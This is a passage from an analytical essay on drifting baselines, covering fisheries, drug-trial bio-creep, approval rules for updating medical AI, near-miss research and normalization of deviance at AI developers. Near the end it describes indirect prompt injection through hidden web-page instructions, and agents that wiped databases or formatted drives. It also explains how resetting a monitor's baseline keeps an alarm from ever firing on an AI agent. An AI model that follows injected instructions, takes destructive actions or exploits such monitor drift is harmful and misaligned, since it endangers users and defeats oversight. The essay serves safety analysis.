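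Alleway and colleagues describe a more serious danger, which they call the "weaponisation" of baselines. Writers and officials have often used a supposedly pristine past as the baseline for land where Indigenous people had lived and managed resources for thousands of years. Treating that land as untouched nature erased their role in it and helped to justify removing them or taking their resources. The earliest date is therefore not automatically the neutral or cautious option.

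The objection is correct about targets, because a historical record can't settle how many groupers people ought to want. It has much less force against using an old baseline to measure change. Trophy weight has fallen 88% since the late 1950s, whether or not someone wants the old reef back. Managers can also report the change since more than one date. They need to know that a loss happened before they can have an informed argument about whether it is acceptable.

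### Baselines that ought to move

In some cases the old baseline is the wrong one to act on. An engineer who sizes storm drains for the rainfall of 1950 will build drains that flood, which is why meteorological agencies regularly update the averages they call normal. Climate Central quotes the climate scientist Deke Arndt making a related point about scale, that global temperature is an important marker but not what a town uses to design its sewers. The engineer needs local figures for present and expected conditions, but a researcher still needs the old figures to measure how far the climate has moved.

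A seal count that was remarkable when hunters had nearly wiped out the population should not alarm anyone after the population has grown back. When a recovery does cause alarm, it is usually because people's baseline is too recent. People who grew up when a species was scarce may see its return as an invasion, and Alleway and colleagues cite cases in which the public perceived recovering animals as invasive or overabundant. Old records would show them that the animals had been common before.

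In his essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly writes that forgetting an old standard can be a good thing. He gives the example of smoking in enclosed public places, which was everywhere in the 1960s and which young people now find hard to imagine tolerating. He also mentions votes for women and the end of rule by kings.

His examples differ from the fisheries because the people who changed the standard knew what they were replacing. Campaigners and doctors argued for years that smoking in public should stop, and legislatures voted on it, whereas nobody argued for having fewer groupers in the Gulf of California.

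## The case that the comparison rule is enough: drift through repeated small approvals

A baseline can slide even when everyone remembers the past and nobody has become comfortable with risk. If an organization compares each new version only with the one before it and tolerates a small loss each time, the losses can add up. Statisticians who work on drug trials have worried about this since at least 2003 and call it bio-creep. If they are right, the comparison rule can move a baseline without the shared beliefs Vaughan described or the forgetting Pauly described.

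### Bio-creep in drug trials

When a proven drug exists for a dangerous disease, researchers usually can't ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. If the new drug has fewer side effects or costs less, they don't require it to work better. They set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much less effective the new drug can be and still pass, and then try to rule out a larger difference.

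Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, points out that a drug that passes such a trial has been shown to be "not unacceptably worse", which is a weaker claim than "at least as good". A large enough trial can even show that a drug is both worse than its comparator and within the margin.

Wide margins are tempting because they allow small trials. In one of Fleming's examples, the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients. With a margin of 15 percentage points, a trial of 300 patients is large enough. But a new drug that cures only 70% would have an 18% chance of passing, and it would leave 50% more patients uncured than the standard drug. With a margin of 10 points, the trial would need 672 patients.

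Fleming also describes a chain of three antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a shortage of white blood cells. The FDA approved the first in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which in his view gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second drug had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second drug, and the true difference could plausibly have been as large as 12 percentage points. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate. With a margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have passed despite being slightly worse than voriconazole.

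The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, largely because the trials defined persistent fever differently. Nobody could have measured the total change along the chain by comparing the published success rates.

The committee stopped that chain, so the example illustrates the danger of creep but doesn't show that it happened. Fleming thinks creep may have happened with antibiotics for ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen for each condition after generations of non-inferiority trials, and some of them may not help patients at all. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and valves that manufacturers test only against earlier generations. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on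 the comparator's original placebo trials, which would serve as a fixed reference point.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 real trials. For each trial, they simulated how often a drug that passed would be less effective than its comparator. The answer depends on what share of the drugs entering such trials are worse than their comparators, which nobody knows. When they assumed that 69% were worse, the median probability that a drug that passed was worse was 56%. The trials therefore filtered out some of the worse drugs, but in most trials a drug that passed was still more likely than not to be worse than the old one. When they assumed that only half were worse, the average probability fell to 36%.

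### How the losses add up

Let m(k) be the performance of version k, with higher values being better, and let ε be the margin. If reviewers compare each version with the previous one, they require

m(k) ≥ m(k−1) − ε.

After n approvals, this guarantees only that

m(n) ≥ m(0) − nε.

If they compare every version with the first one instead, the guarantee is

m(n) ≥ m(0) − ε,

however many updates there have been. With a margin of 0.05, ten approvals under the first rule could take a score from 0.90 to 0.40, and every reviewer would have applied the rule correctly.

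Some drug trials use a relative margin, such as a requirement that the new drug keep at least half of the comparator's benefit. The permitted losses compound if each approved drug becomes the comparator for the next. After three approvals, a drug could have an eighth of the original benefit even though each approval was valid.

These are limits on what the rule permits. How far performance really falls also depends on the versions that developers submit.

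### An update rule for medical AI

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) applies this reasoning to software that diagnoses disease. It responds to an FDA proposal to let manufacturers deploy updates under a procedure agreed in advance. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so a chain of approvals can grow much longer.

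They measured each version by its sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than the margin and at least one improved. Requiring an improvement does not prevent a steady decline.

Suppose the margin is 0.05. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The second does the reverse, lowering specificity by 0.025 and raising sensitivity by 0.0125. Both updates are acceptable, since each has one small loss and one improvement. Yet after the pair, both measures are 0.0125 lower than at the start:

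−0.025 + 0.0125 = −0.0125.

If the developer keeps alternating, twenty updates lower sensitivity and specificity by 0.125 each, so a classifier that began at 0.79 on both would end at 0.665.

A reviewer who compared each version with the original would have accepted the first update and rejected the second, because by then both measures were worse. The reviewer would also have rejected every later update.

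### The policies

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for deciding which updates to approve. Their Reset policy tests each proposed version against the most recently approved one, while Baseline tests it against the original, both at the conventional 5% significance level. For comparison, they included Blind, which approves every update, and Fixed, which approves none.

Reset and Baseline can both approve unacceptable versions by chance, regardless of which comparator they use. A test at the 5% significance level can pass up to one in twenty unacceptable versions, so a developer who submits a hundred of them may get about five approved.

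Their BAC policy, named after the "bad approval count", deals with both problems. It counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, and it works as follows:

1. The developer submits a version, and the tests use only patient data collected afterwards, so the version can't have trained on them.
2. The policy tests the version against the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and so on up to the current one. It stops at the first failure.
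3. If the version passes every test within a set waiting time, it replaces the current one.
4. Each set of tests uses up part of an error budget. The policy makes the tests strict enough that the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window stays below a chosen limit. In the simulations the limit was 0.2 and the window was 15 rounds long.

When a set of tests drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. Otherwise the budget would run down, and later updates would have little chance of approval, however good they were.

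A variant called BABR gives developers more budget when they produce real improvements. If a version proves better than the last benchmark on the measures, it becomes the new benchmark and adds to the budget. Ordinary approvals don't add to the budget, because a developer could accumulate them by switching back and forth between two almost equal versions.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows the sensitivity they reported for each policy in the preprint of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The first column of results gives the sensitivity of the last approved version, and the others give the average over the whole simulation. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

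| Policy | Steady decline (final) | Rise and fall (average) | Growing training data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

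In the first simulation, the developer submitted the alternating sequence of small losses and smaller gains over 200 rounds. Reset approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell by about 0.07. Baseline, BAC and BABR each approved about one and stayed close to the original. This result is the clearest support for the view that the rule is enough, because the simulated reviewers had no culture or memory to lose. But Feng and colleagues designed the sequence to produce creep, so the result doesn't show how often real developers would submit one like it.

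The second simulation is more realistic and less favourable to a fixed anchor. The submitted versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better every ten rounds. Baseline did worst of the policies that test updates, because once the software had become much better than the original, a version could lose most of that improvement and still look acceptable by comparison. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and the quality of the approved software rose and fell with the submissions. Reset, BAC and BABR mostly avoided these swings because they compared new versions with the improved software. Reset had a slightly higher average than BAC and BABR because it used a less strict significance level.

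In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing body of data. Blind did best because nearly all the updates were good and it never delayed one. The testing policies eventually caught up, since a developer whose small improvement was rejected would later submit a larger one. In the fourth simulation, each submitted version was 0.04 better than the current one on both measures. Reset averaged 0.771 and BAC 0.753, so BAC's extra protection modestly reduced performance when there was little to protect against.

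Comparing with every approved version was therefore safer in these simulations than comparing with only the first or only the last. Feng and colleagues concede that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

Later researchers have looked for guarantees that last longer. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets an error budget for the whole life of an AI system that analyses studies. Before each test, the developer must freeze the complete update, including its instructions, tools and thresholds. The procedure then tests the update on newly simulated data that the developer has never seen and keeps the current version if the update fails.

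Fresh data can be hard to get outside a simulation. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which describes a joint project with Feng and others, acknowledges that developers may not be able to collect a new test set for each of many small, rapid updates. One aim of the project was to find a safe way to reuse the same benchmark data. Reusing any fixed anchor is risky because developers who choose updates by their scores on one stored test set can end up with a system that does well on that set and worse elsewhere.

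### Whether the submissions get worse

The main objection to the claim that the comparison rule is enough is that a steady decline also requires a supply of slightly worse versions. If updates were as likely to raise performance as to lower it, comparing each version with the last would let the baseline wander in both directions.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, tested how much the supply matters. They simulated chains of 11 drug trials, one against a placebo and then ten against an approved drug, and ran each setting 1,000 times. Creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial and the analysis was sound. Even in the worst setting, only 6% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in many settings none did.

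Two features of the simulation help to explain this result. The comparator was the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit, so a slightly worse newcomer didn't normally become the next standard. The quality of new drugs also didn't depend on the quality of the current one. In a separate set of simulations, Everson-Stewart and Emerson removed this second safeguard by letting the average new drug follow the current standard, at a slightly lower level. In one setting, 23% of the chains then approved an ineffective drug, even with a correct analysis. With the old, fixed supply of drugs, none had. (The share of patients who could benefit was also falling in both cases.)

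A software update usually starts from the current version, so AI updates may resemble the simulations in which quality was inherited. But developers also try to improve each version, and some succeed. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer might still submit a worse version because it wants a simpler or cheaper product, or because it has repeatedly tuned its model to quirks of the training data.

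*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often apparent improvements are false when developers accept every update that scores higher on their validation data. On separate test data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced, depending on the collection of datasets. Among updates that had appeared to gain half a percentage point or less, the share was between 38% and 64%. The main reason is that the developer picks the best of many candidates and judges it on the same data, which favours candidates that were lucky. Sunaryono's alternative uses separate data for choosing and judging, and accepts an update only if its gain is clearly larger than a set minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%.

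This shows that bad approvals can be common without any change in attitudes, but it doesn't show creep. Sunaryono judged single updates, and most of the accepted ones were real improvements, so a long series of them might well have raised the score overall.

Performance may also improve on the cases developers are checking while declining on those they have stopped checking. *ESCROW* (2026) reports an experiment on this with an AI agent for business workflows. The researchers replayed feedback from four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases in each, and updated the agent after each one. In one condition, they didn't carry earlier solved cases forward into later updates or tests. Over the four rounds, that agent's success rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. On new cases it did about as well as an agent whose developers had kept the old ones, so a team looking only at recent work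 would have missed the decline. This is a single experiment with four rounds, but it is closer to how companies maintain AI agents than the drug simulations are.

### When the population changes

All these guarantees are weaker if the patients or tasks change. Drug researchers use the term "constancy assumption" for the assumption that an old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic that was once highly effective but that many infections now resist. A trial that compares a new drug with vancomycin in patients with resistant infections might find them equally good when neither works.

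Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that this was the largest source of bio-creep among well-analysed trials. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45% along the chain, an ineffective drug was approved in as many as 16.3% of chains. Larger trials helped less than they had before, because adding patients could not correct an outdated assumption about the comparator.

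In their last simulation, Feng and colleagues let performance rise and fall over time while the developer kept submitting versions that were worse on average. BAC still worked if the new version was worse at every moment, but it failed when the new version was sometimes better, because a bad update could look good while it was being tested. The last approved version had a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original would have had 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a follow-up from December 2020, tries to design policies that cope with such shifts.

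A more recent proposal separates changes in the model from changes in the test data. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) defines the "learning" of version V as

learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V),

where S is the score, M_V is the new model, M_{V−1} is the previous one and D_V is the current test data. If a score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but the old model also gets 0.90 on the new data, the model has learned nothing and the test has become easier. The paper adds a measure of "retention", which tracks performance on earlier datasets. Both are needed, since the learning formula compares only neighbouring versions and could miss a long decline for the same reason that Reset does.

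### The monitoring example, eight updates later

The invented company from earlier had an agent with 2.0 flagged actions per 1,000 runs and an alarm limit 25% above the baseline. Its first update raised the rate by 20%, to 2.4. Suppose that every later update does the same. After n updates the rate is

2.0 × 1.2^n,

which gives 2.4, 2.88, 3.46, 4.15, 4.98, 5.97, 7.17 and 8.6 over eight updates.

If the company keeps its original limit of 2.5, the alarm goes off at the second update. If it resets the baseline each time, the alarm never goes off, even if everyone at the company remembers the original rate, because each 20% rise is within the 25% limit. After eight updates, the rate is 4.3 times the original and the new limit is 10.75.

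However, approving a model is a different decision from resetting its monitor, so the results from medical AI only partly apply here. Higher sensitivity is better if nothing else changes, but a higher flag rate can be good, bad or neither. If the agent now takes 4.3 times as many actions per run and the same share is flagged, 8.6 is the right baseline. The original limit would then have produced false alarms from the second update onwards.

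A fixed limit can also be too lenient, as Baseline was in the second simulation. If improvements to the agent had cut its flag rate to 1.0, a later update could more than double it to 2.4 without reaching the old limit. To catch both kinds of change, the company would have to compare the new rate with both the original rate and the best rate so far, all measured on the same stored tasks.

In one respect, resetting a monitor is riskier than the Reset policy. Under Reset, the old version stays unless the developer has enough data to show that the new one is acceptable, but the company in the example moves its baseline whenever the alarm has not gone off. A mistaken reset also does its harm later than a mistaken approval, because it leaves the system unchanged but makes staff less likely to notice when the system next gets worse.

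### What the rule leaves unexplained

NASA's handling of the O-rings partly fits this account. Mulloy checked whether new damage was within the experience base, which meant comparing each flight with what earlier reviews had accepted, much as Reset does. But a rule with a small margin would have grounded the shuttle after flight 51-B, when the erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum. People had to decide that such a large departure was acceptable. NASA also had a stricter written definition of what should keep a launch constraint in force, and the comparison rule can't explain why managers used a looser one.

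An automatic monitor needs no such decision. If it compares new data with a moving baseline of recent data, a slow enough rise will never trigger the alarm, whatever the staff believe or remember. The comparison rule then fully explains why the alarm didn't go off, though someone still has to find out why the rate was rising.

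## Are small steps overlooked, accepted or forgotten?

Records of a decision to move a baseline can look the same whichever account is right, because in each case someone compared a new result with a recent one and approved it. The accounts differ on what that person knew. NASA's engineers had seen the earlier O-ring damage and argued about it before they accepted it. The young fisheries scientist in Pauly's essay has never learned that tuna once lived nearby. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it may know the whole history and still approve every step correctly.

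Whether small steps are overlooked, accepted or forgotten affects which remedy is worth trying. Old records can help people who never saw them, but may do little for a group that has read them and decided the change is acceptable.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what we should expect to find if each account is the main explanation for a drifting baseline. The entries are inferences from the accounts, not research findings.

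| | Normalization of deviance | Shifting baseline syndrome | Comparison rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The files hold the original standard, the departures and the reasons for accepting them | Early records are missing, or nobody consults them | Each approval is correct, and only the total is alarming |
| Staff turnover | Newcomers are surprised at first, then learn what their colleagues accept | The baseline moves faster as experienced people leave | Turnover makes no difference |
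| Dissent | People object early on, and later reviewers answer them with precedents | Older people object, and colleagues treat their accounts as anecdotes | Nobody has much reason to object to any single step |
| Remedy | Someone outside the group makes it justify the total departure from the original standard | Staff recover the old records and use them | Reviewers add a comparison with a fixed anchor |

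Turnover is probably the easiest of these to check, because an organization knows when its staff joined. If forgetting causes the drift, long-serving staff should remember a different baseline from newcomers. The survey of English bird professionals found no such difference. Under Vaughan's account, replacing people should help only briefly because the replacements inherit the precedents, and NASA's experience between Challenger and Columbia fits that.

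Dissent shows that someone noticed the change, so Boisjoly's memo is enough to establish that Thiokol had not simply overlooked the erosion. Silence is much harder to interpret, because people may have forgotten the old baseline, accepted the change, or followed a rule that gave them nothing to object to.

A fixed anchor would help under all three accounts, but to different degrees. If the comparison rule is the whole problem, an anchor with a firm limit should solve it. If staff have forgotten how things used to be, seeing the old figure may be enough to change their minds. But a group that has normalized a departure can see its full size and still explain it away. NASA had a written rule against debris throughout the years it accepted foam loss, so a group like this also needs someone with the authority to enforce the anchor.

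An organization can show more than one of these patterns. NASA, for example, generally knew about foam losses and accepted them, but it overlooked two in the series.

### How a near miss changes a decision

Vaughan's account requires people to become more comfortable with a danger they can see. Laboratory research on near misses tests part of that idea. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as "chance-dependent good outcomes". This definition excludes disasters that people avert through heroic last-minute effort rather than luck.

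Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the calculated statistical risk, so a manager may know the official odds and still feel that they don't quite apply.

In their second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups of participants the same data about failures, and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. Comparing the groups is a good way to isolate the influence of a near miss. It also rules out forgetting as an explanation, since the participants had only just read about the near misses.

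The experiment resembles the O-ring decisions in that people learn of a danger and become less worried by it. It doesn't reproduce the rest of Vaughan's account, in which each official acceptance became a precedent for the next. Because it studies individuals, it can show how one safe outcome affects a choice but not how that choice becomes official policy.

Near misses don't always make people complacent. According to the abstract of the 2012 paper by Tinsley and colleagues, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate the danger of later hazards and make riskier decisions when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. The researchers tried to explain both complacency and action, using situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

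If a storm turns away an hour before reaching a rig, the crew could conclude from the same event that the rig survives storms or that it would have been destroyed if the wind had not changed. NASA managers faced a similar choice after flight 51-B, when a primary O-ring failed completely and the secondary ring held. They could treat this as proof that the backup worked or as a warning that only one damaged ring had prevented a leak.

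*Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. That is too strong, because researchers in the field are trying to explain why responses vary. The article is more convincing about why people are so easily reassured. Most have never had a serious accident, so their own experience suggests that the precautions are unnecessary.

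### When a clean record is evidence of safety

People may be right to feel safer after an uneventful trial, because a clean record is evidence of safety. That evidence is often much weaker than it feels, and its strength can be calculated.

The calculation for the shuttle's safe flights can also be turned round, to ask which failure rates a clean record leaves plausible. Suppose an AI agent completes 100 independent runs without a serious failure. If it failed on 2% of runs, a record that clean would still occur about 13% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only when the failure rate reaches about 3%, since

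0.97^100 ≈ 0.048.

Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure is the usual shortcut for estimating the highest failure rate still plausible at the 95% level. After 100 such runs, that rate is 3%. An operator who wanted to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The effect on a reasonable person's beliefs can also be worked out. Imagine an operator who initially thinks that the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A clean record of 100 runs has a 36.6% chance of occurring at the higher rate and a 99.0% chance at the lower one. The operator should now give the higher rate a probability of

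0.366 / (0.366 + 0.990) ≈ 0.27.

The operator is right to feel safer, because the probability that the agent fails once in every hundred runs has fallen from 50% to 27%. But a 27% chance of that failure rate would still be a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

All this assumes that the trials were alike. Suppose instead that the 100 runs came from ten successive versions of the agent, with ten runs each. If the failure rate of one version told us nothing about the next, only the last ten runs would be evidence about the current version. Since

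0.74^10 ≈ 0.049,

those ten runs leave failure rates of up to about 26% plausible. In reality, successive versions have a lot in common, so the appropriate limit is probably somewhere between 3% and 26%. Its exact position depends on how much the update changed, and a count of safe runs can't answer that.

A record of safe operation becomes weaker evidence when conditions change, just as it does when the system changes. The number of safe flights before Challenger's last launch was almost irrelevant to that launch, because none of them had taken off in comparable cold.

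The count is also accurate only if someone notices every failure. If an agent leaks a password in one of its 100 runs and nobody checks, the company will record 100 clean runs.

Near misses can make a clean record much more useful, provided that staff don't file them as ordinary successes. Suppose that five of the agent's 100 runs were near misses, and engineers judge that each had a one-in-five chance of ending in a serious failure. The estimated failure rate is then

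0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or one failure in every hundred runs. There was a 33% chance that all five would end safely, so the clean record does not contradict this estimate. The engineers' judgment could be wrong, of course. But it gives the company something to investigate, whereas a count of zero failures gives it only an upper limit.

### Does gradual change escape notice?

The near-miss experiments concern dangers that people know about. People may also fail to notice a change if it is slow enough. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) appeared to show this in four experiments, but its results are no longer reliable evidence.

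Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. Max Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025 he wrote on the site that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* catalogue of replications also lists one failed attempt, which may be the one Bazerman described, and no successful ones.

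Journals had already retracted other papers by Gino when O'Grady (2023), in *Honesty papers retracted for data 'discrepancies'*, reported that colleagues were examining more of her work. A failed replication doesn't prove that this paper's data were false, but together with Bazerman's statement it is reason enough not to rely on the reported effects.

The design was meant to separate what people believe from what they are willing to approve. Participants looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each picture had an estimate of the amount under it, and participants either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. For one group, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated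 estimates for six rounds.

In the first experiment, with 76 participants, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. These approvals could have been deliberate. Approvers received 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate, and faced a 10% chance of a $5 penalty, which costs 50 cents on average. So someone who knew the estimate was inflated would still have gained slightly, on average, by approving it.

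The other three experiments tried to deal with this. In the second, 74 participants spent twelve rounds as approvers, then estimated the contents themselves and were paid for the estimate only if it was close. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the abrupt group. If that result were sound, it would mean people had come to believe some of the inflation, but far from all of it.

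The third experiment had 148 participants, half of whom were not paid for approvals. The reported gap between the gradual and abrupt groups remained, with approval rates of 31% and 16% without payment and 56% and 32% with it. In the fourth, 65 participants earned a dollar each time they correctly judged whether an estimate was accurate. The gradual group approved 19% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 3%. The significance test for that comparison treated each person's six answers as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it was.

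Even a successful replication would not show whether the gradual group approved inflated estimates more often because it overlooked a slow change or because it had seen fewer accurate examples. Before the estimates reached $14, the abrupt group saw ten jars with roughly accurate labels, but the gradual group saw only one (apart from three practice jars that both groups saw). Researchers could test the second explanation by keeping a correctly labelled jar on the screen. If the gradual group still approved inflated estimates more often, the shortage of accurate examples would be a poor explanation.

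Gino and Bazerman also cited vision research in which people often failed to notice gradual changes in front of them. Their own experiments were meant to establish whether the same happens when people judge conduct.

A separate experiment studied people's own cheating instead of their tolerance of others'. The researchers, quoted in Big Think, reported that half of the participants cheated when the reward was 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the final round, when it was $2.50. Among participants who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30% cheated in the final round.

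One explanation is that people excuse a small offence and then reuse the excuse for a larger one. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* calls this "moral disengagement" and gives the example of someone thinking that nobody got hurt. Reeck (2025), in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, says researchers have suggested that gradual change is one of the factors that make moral disengagement easier. On this view, people notice the small steps and talk themselves into accepting them.

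But people who had cheated twice without being caught also had some evidence that nobody was checking, which the others lacked. The difference between 60% and 30% could therefore come partly from an ordinary inference that punishment was unlikely, much as a manager might infer low risk from a run of safe flights.

### When standards become stricter

Drift doesn't always make people more tolerant. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them to pick out the blue ones. The share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue.

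The same thing happened with judgments that matter more. Participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants about it, and even when they instructed and paid them to resist it.

The shuttle record, where acceptable damage expanded over the years, may differ from these experiments because O-ring damage was becoming more common, while the clear cases in the experiments were becoming rarer. People who judge each case partly by comparison with others they have recently seen could make both errors. They could come to see erosion as ordinary after finding it on most flights, or call a bluish purple dot blue after going a while without seeing a truly blue one.

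This connection is speculative, because people judging dots have no launch schedule to meet and don't have to sign off on their judgments. NASA also had written limits, which its managers revised through formal decisions. But if the mechanism works in both directions, a group could become more tolerant simply because it sees more bad cases, without any of the official reviews that Vaughan considers essential.

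It would also create a problem for an organization whose AI monitor depends on human reviewers. Suppose that reviewers initially mark 50 of every 1,000 transcripts as dangerous. The developer then improves the agent, and only 20 would qualify by the reviewers' original standard. If the reviewers have widened their idea of danger, they might still mark 45. The monitor would show almost no progress, and managers might abandon a change that had worked. Adding some of the original transcripts to the reviewers' queue would reveal the shift, as long as the reviewers didn't recognize them.

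Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In visual search, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and older research on vigilance found the same with single images. A developer therefore can't assume that reviewers will become too strict as serious incidents grow less common, because they may instead become worse at spotting those incidents.

### Whether field studies could have found nothing

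All these experiments use short, low-stakes tasks, so the case for normalization in real workplaces rests on field research and accident investigations. Sedlar and colleagues (2023) qualitatively reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance across high-risk industries. So researchers in many settings have found the concept useful, but how strongly their studies support the theory depends on whether any of them could have produced a negative result.

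The hindsight problem in the shuttle cases applies here too, since an investigator who begins with an accident will nearly always find earlier departures. If the investigator then labels the accepted ones "normalized", the study is bound to find normalization. Interviews have a similar weakness when the researcher recruits people to talk about rule-breaking that has become routine. Such studies can explain how normalization works once it is under way, and Vaughan's research is valuable for that reason. But we can't use even a large number of cases chosen this way to estimate how often organizations normalize departures or how often they notice and correct them.

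To test the theory, researchers would have to choose sites before the outcomes were known and decide in advance which results would count against it. They would also need a full list of departures and each person's private estimates of the risk, both of which are missing for NASA. The near-miss experiments allow for a contrary result in a small way, because the group that read about near misses could have made the same choices as the group that did not, which would have counted against the theory.

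## How AI developers have moved their safety reference points

Researchers can look for drift at AI developers before anyone knows the outcome. Several developers publish dated versions of the rules they intend to follow as their models become more dangerous, so outsiders can check which way the rules have moved. Some writers have already concluded that these companies are repeating NASA's mistakes.

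### The argument that AI companies resemble NASA

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies trust the output of language models too much, especially in agents that act on a user's behalf. Such agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Rehberger thinks no model will resist this consistently, so the surrounding software has to check the model's output before it takes effect. He sees companies skipping these checks, or dropping human oversight, because "it worked last time".

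In Rehberger's account, "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline and organizations forget why they had guardrails. This is broader than Vaughan's theory. The engineers she studied knew about the erosion and approved it, while Rehberger allows that some designers may be unaware of the danger. An organization that has forgotten why it had a guardrail is more like Pauly's fisheries scientists.

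His examples include agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. He also notes that chatbots came with warnings that they could make mistakes, and that three years after ChatGPT's release, vendors were selling agents with warnings that the agent might compromise the user's system. The later warning describes a worse risk, but for a different product. The examples are good evidence that companies tolerate a known weakness, but weaker evidence that they once refused to.

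The programmer Simon Willison shared the worry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), a short comment on the essay, and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a large, well-publicized loss. He summarized deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, but Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed their protocols. This difference matters because an AI company could drift a long way while completing every required step.

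Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) build their argument on that possibility in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They find four mechanisms that AI developers share with the organizations behind Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. One is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, so whoever wants a delay has to justify it. Another is false assurance from prior success, which leads developers to treat each uneventful release as a reason to go ahead with the next. A third is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, which keeps safety teams' findings from the people who decide on releases.

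The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing gave MCAS, a flight-control program on the 737 MAX, more authority in stages, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where the companies define, conduct and enforce the tests meant to constrain them. But "erosion" implies that oversight was once stronger, and they also describe AI governance as embryonic, which suggests that there was no established oversight to erode.

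### A test for telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how often such conditions end in failure. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. The departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of safety policies are equally consistent with normalization and with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

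They propose a way to distinguish learning from normalizing risk. They expect a company that is learning to make revisions in response to new information about safety, and to qualify or strengthen its thresholds. They expect a company that is normalizing risk to make revisions in response to competitive events, make its procedures more permissive, and further entrench its provisions for adjusting to competitors. They leave testing this to future work.

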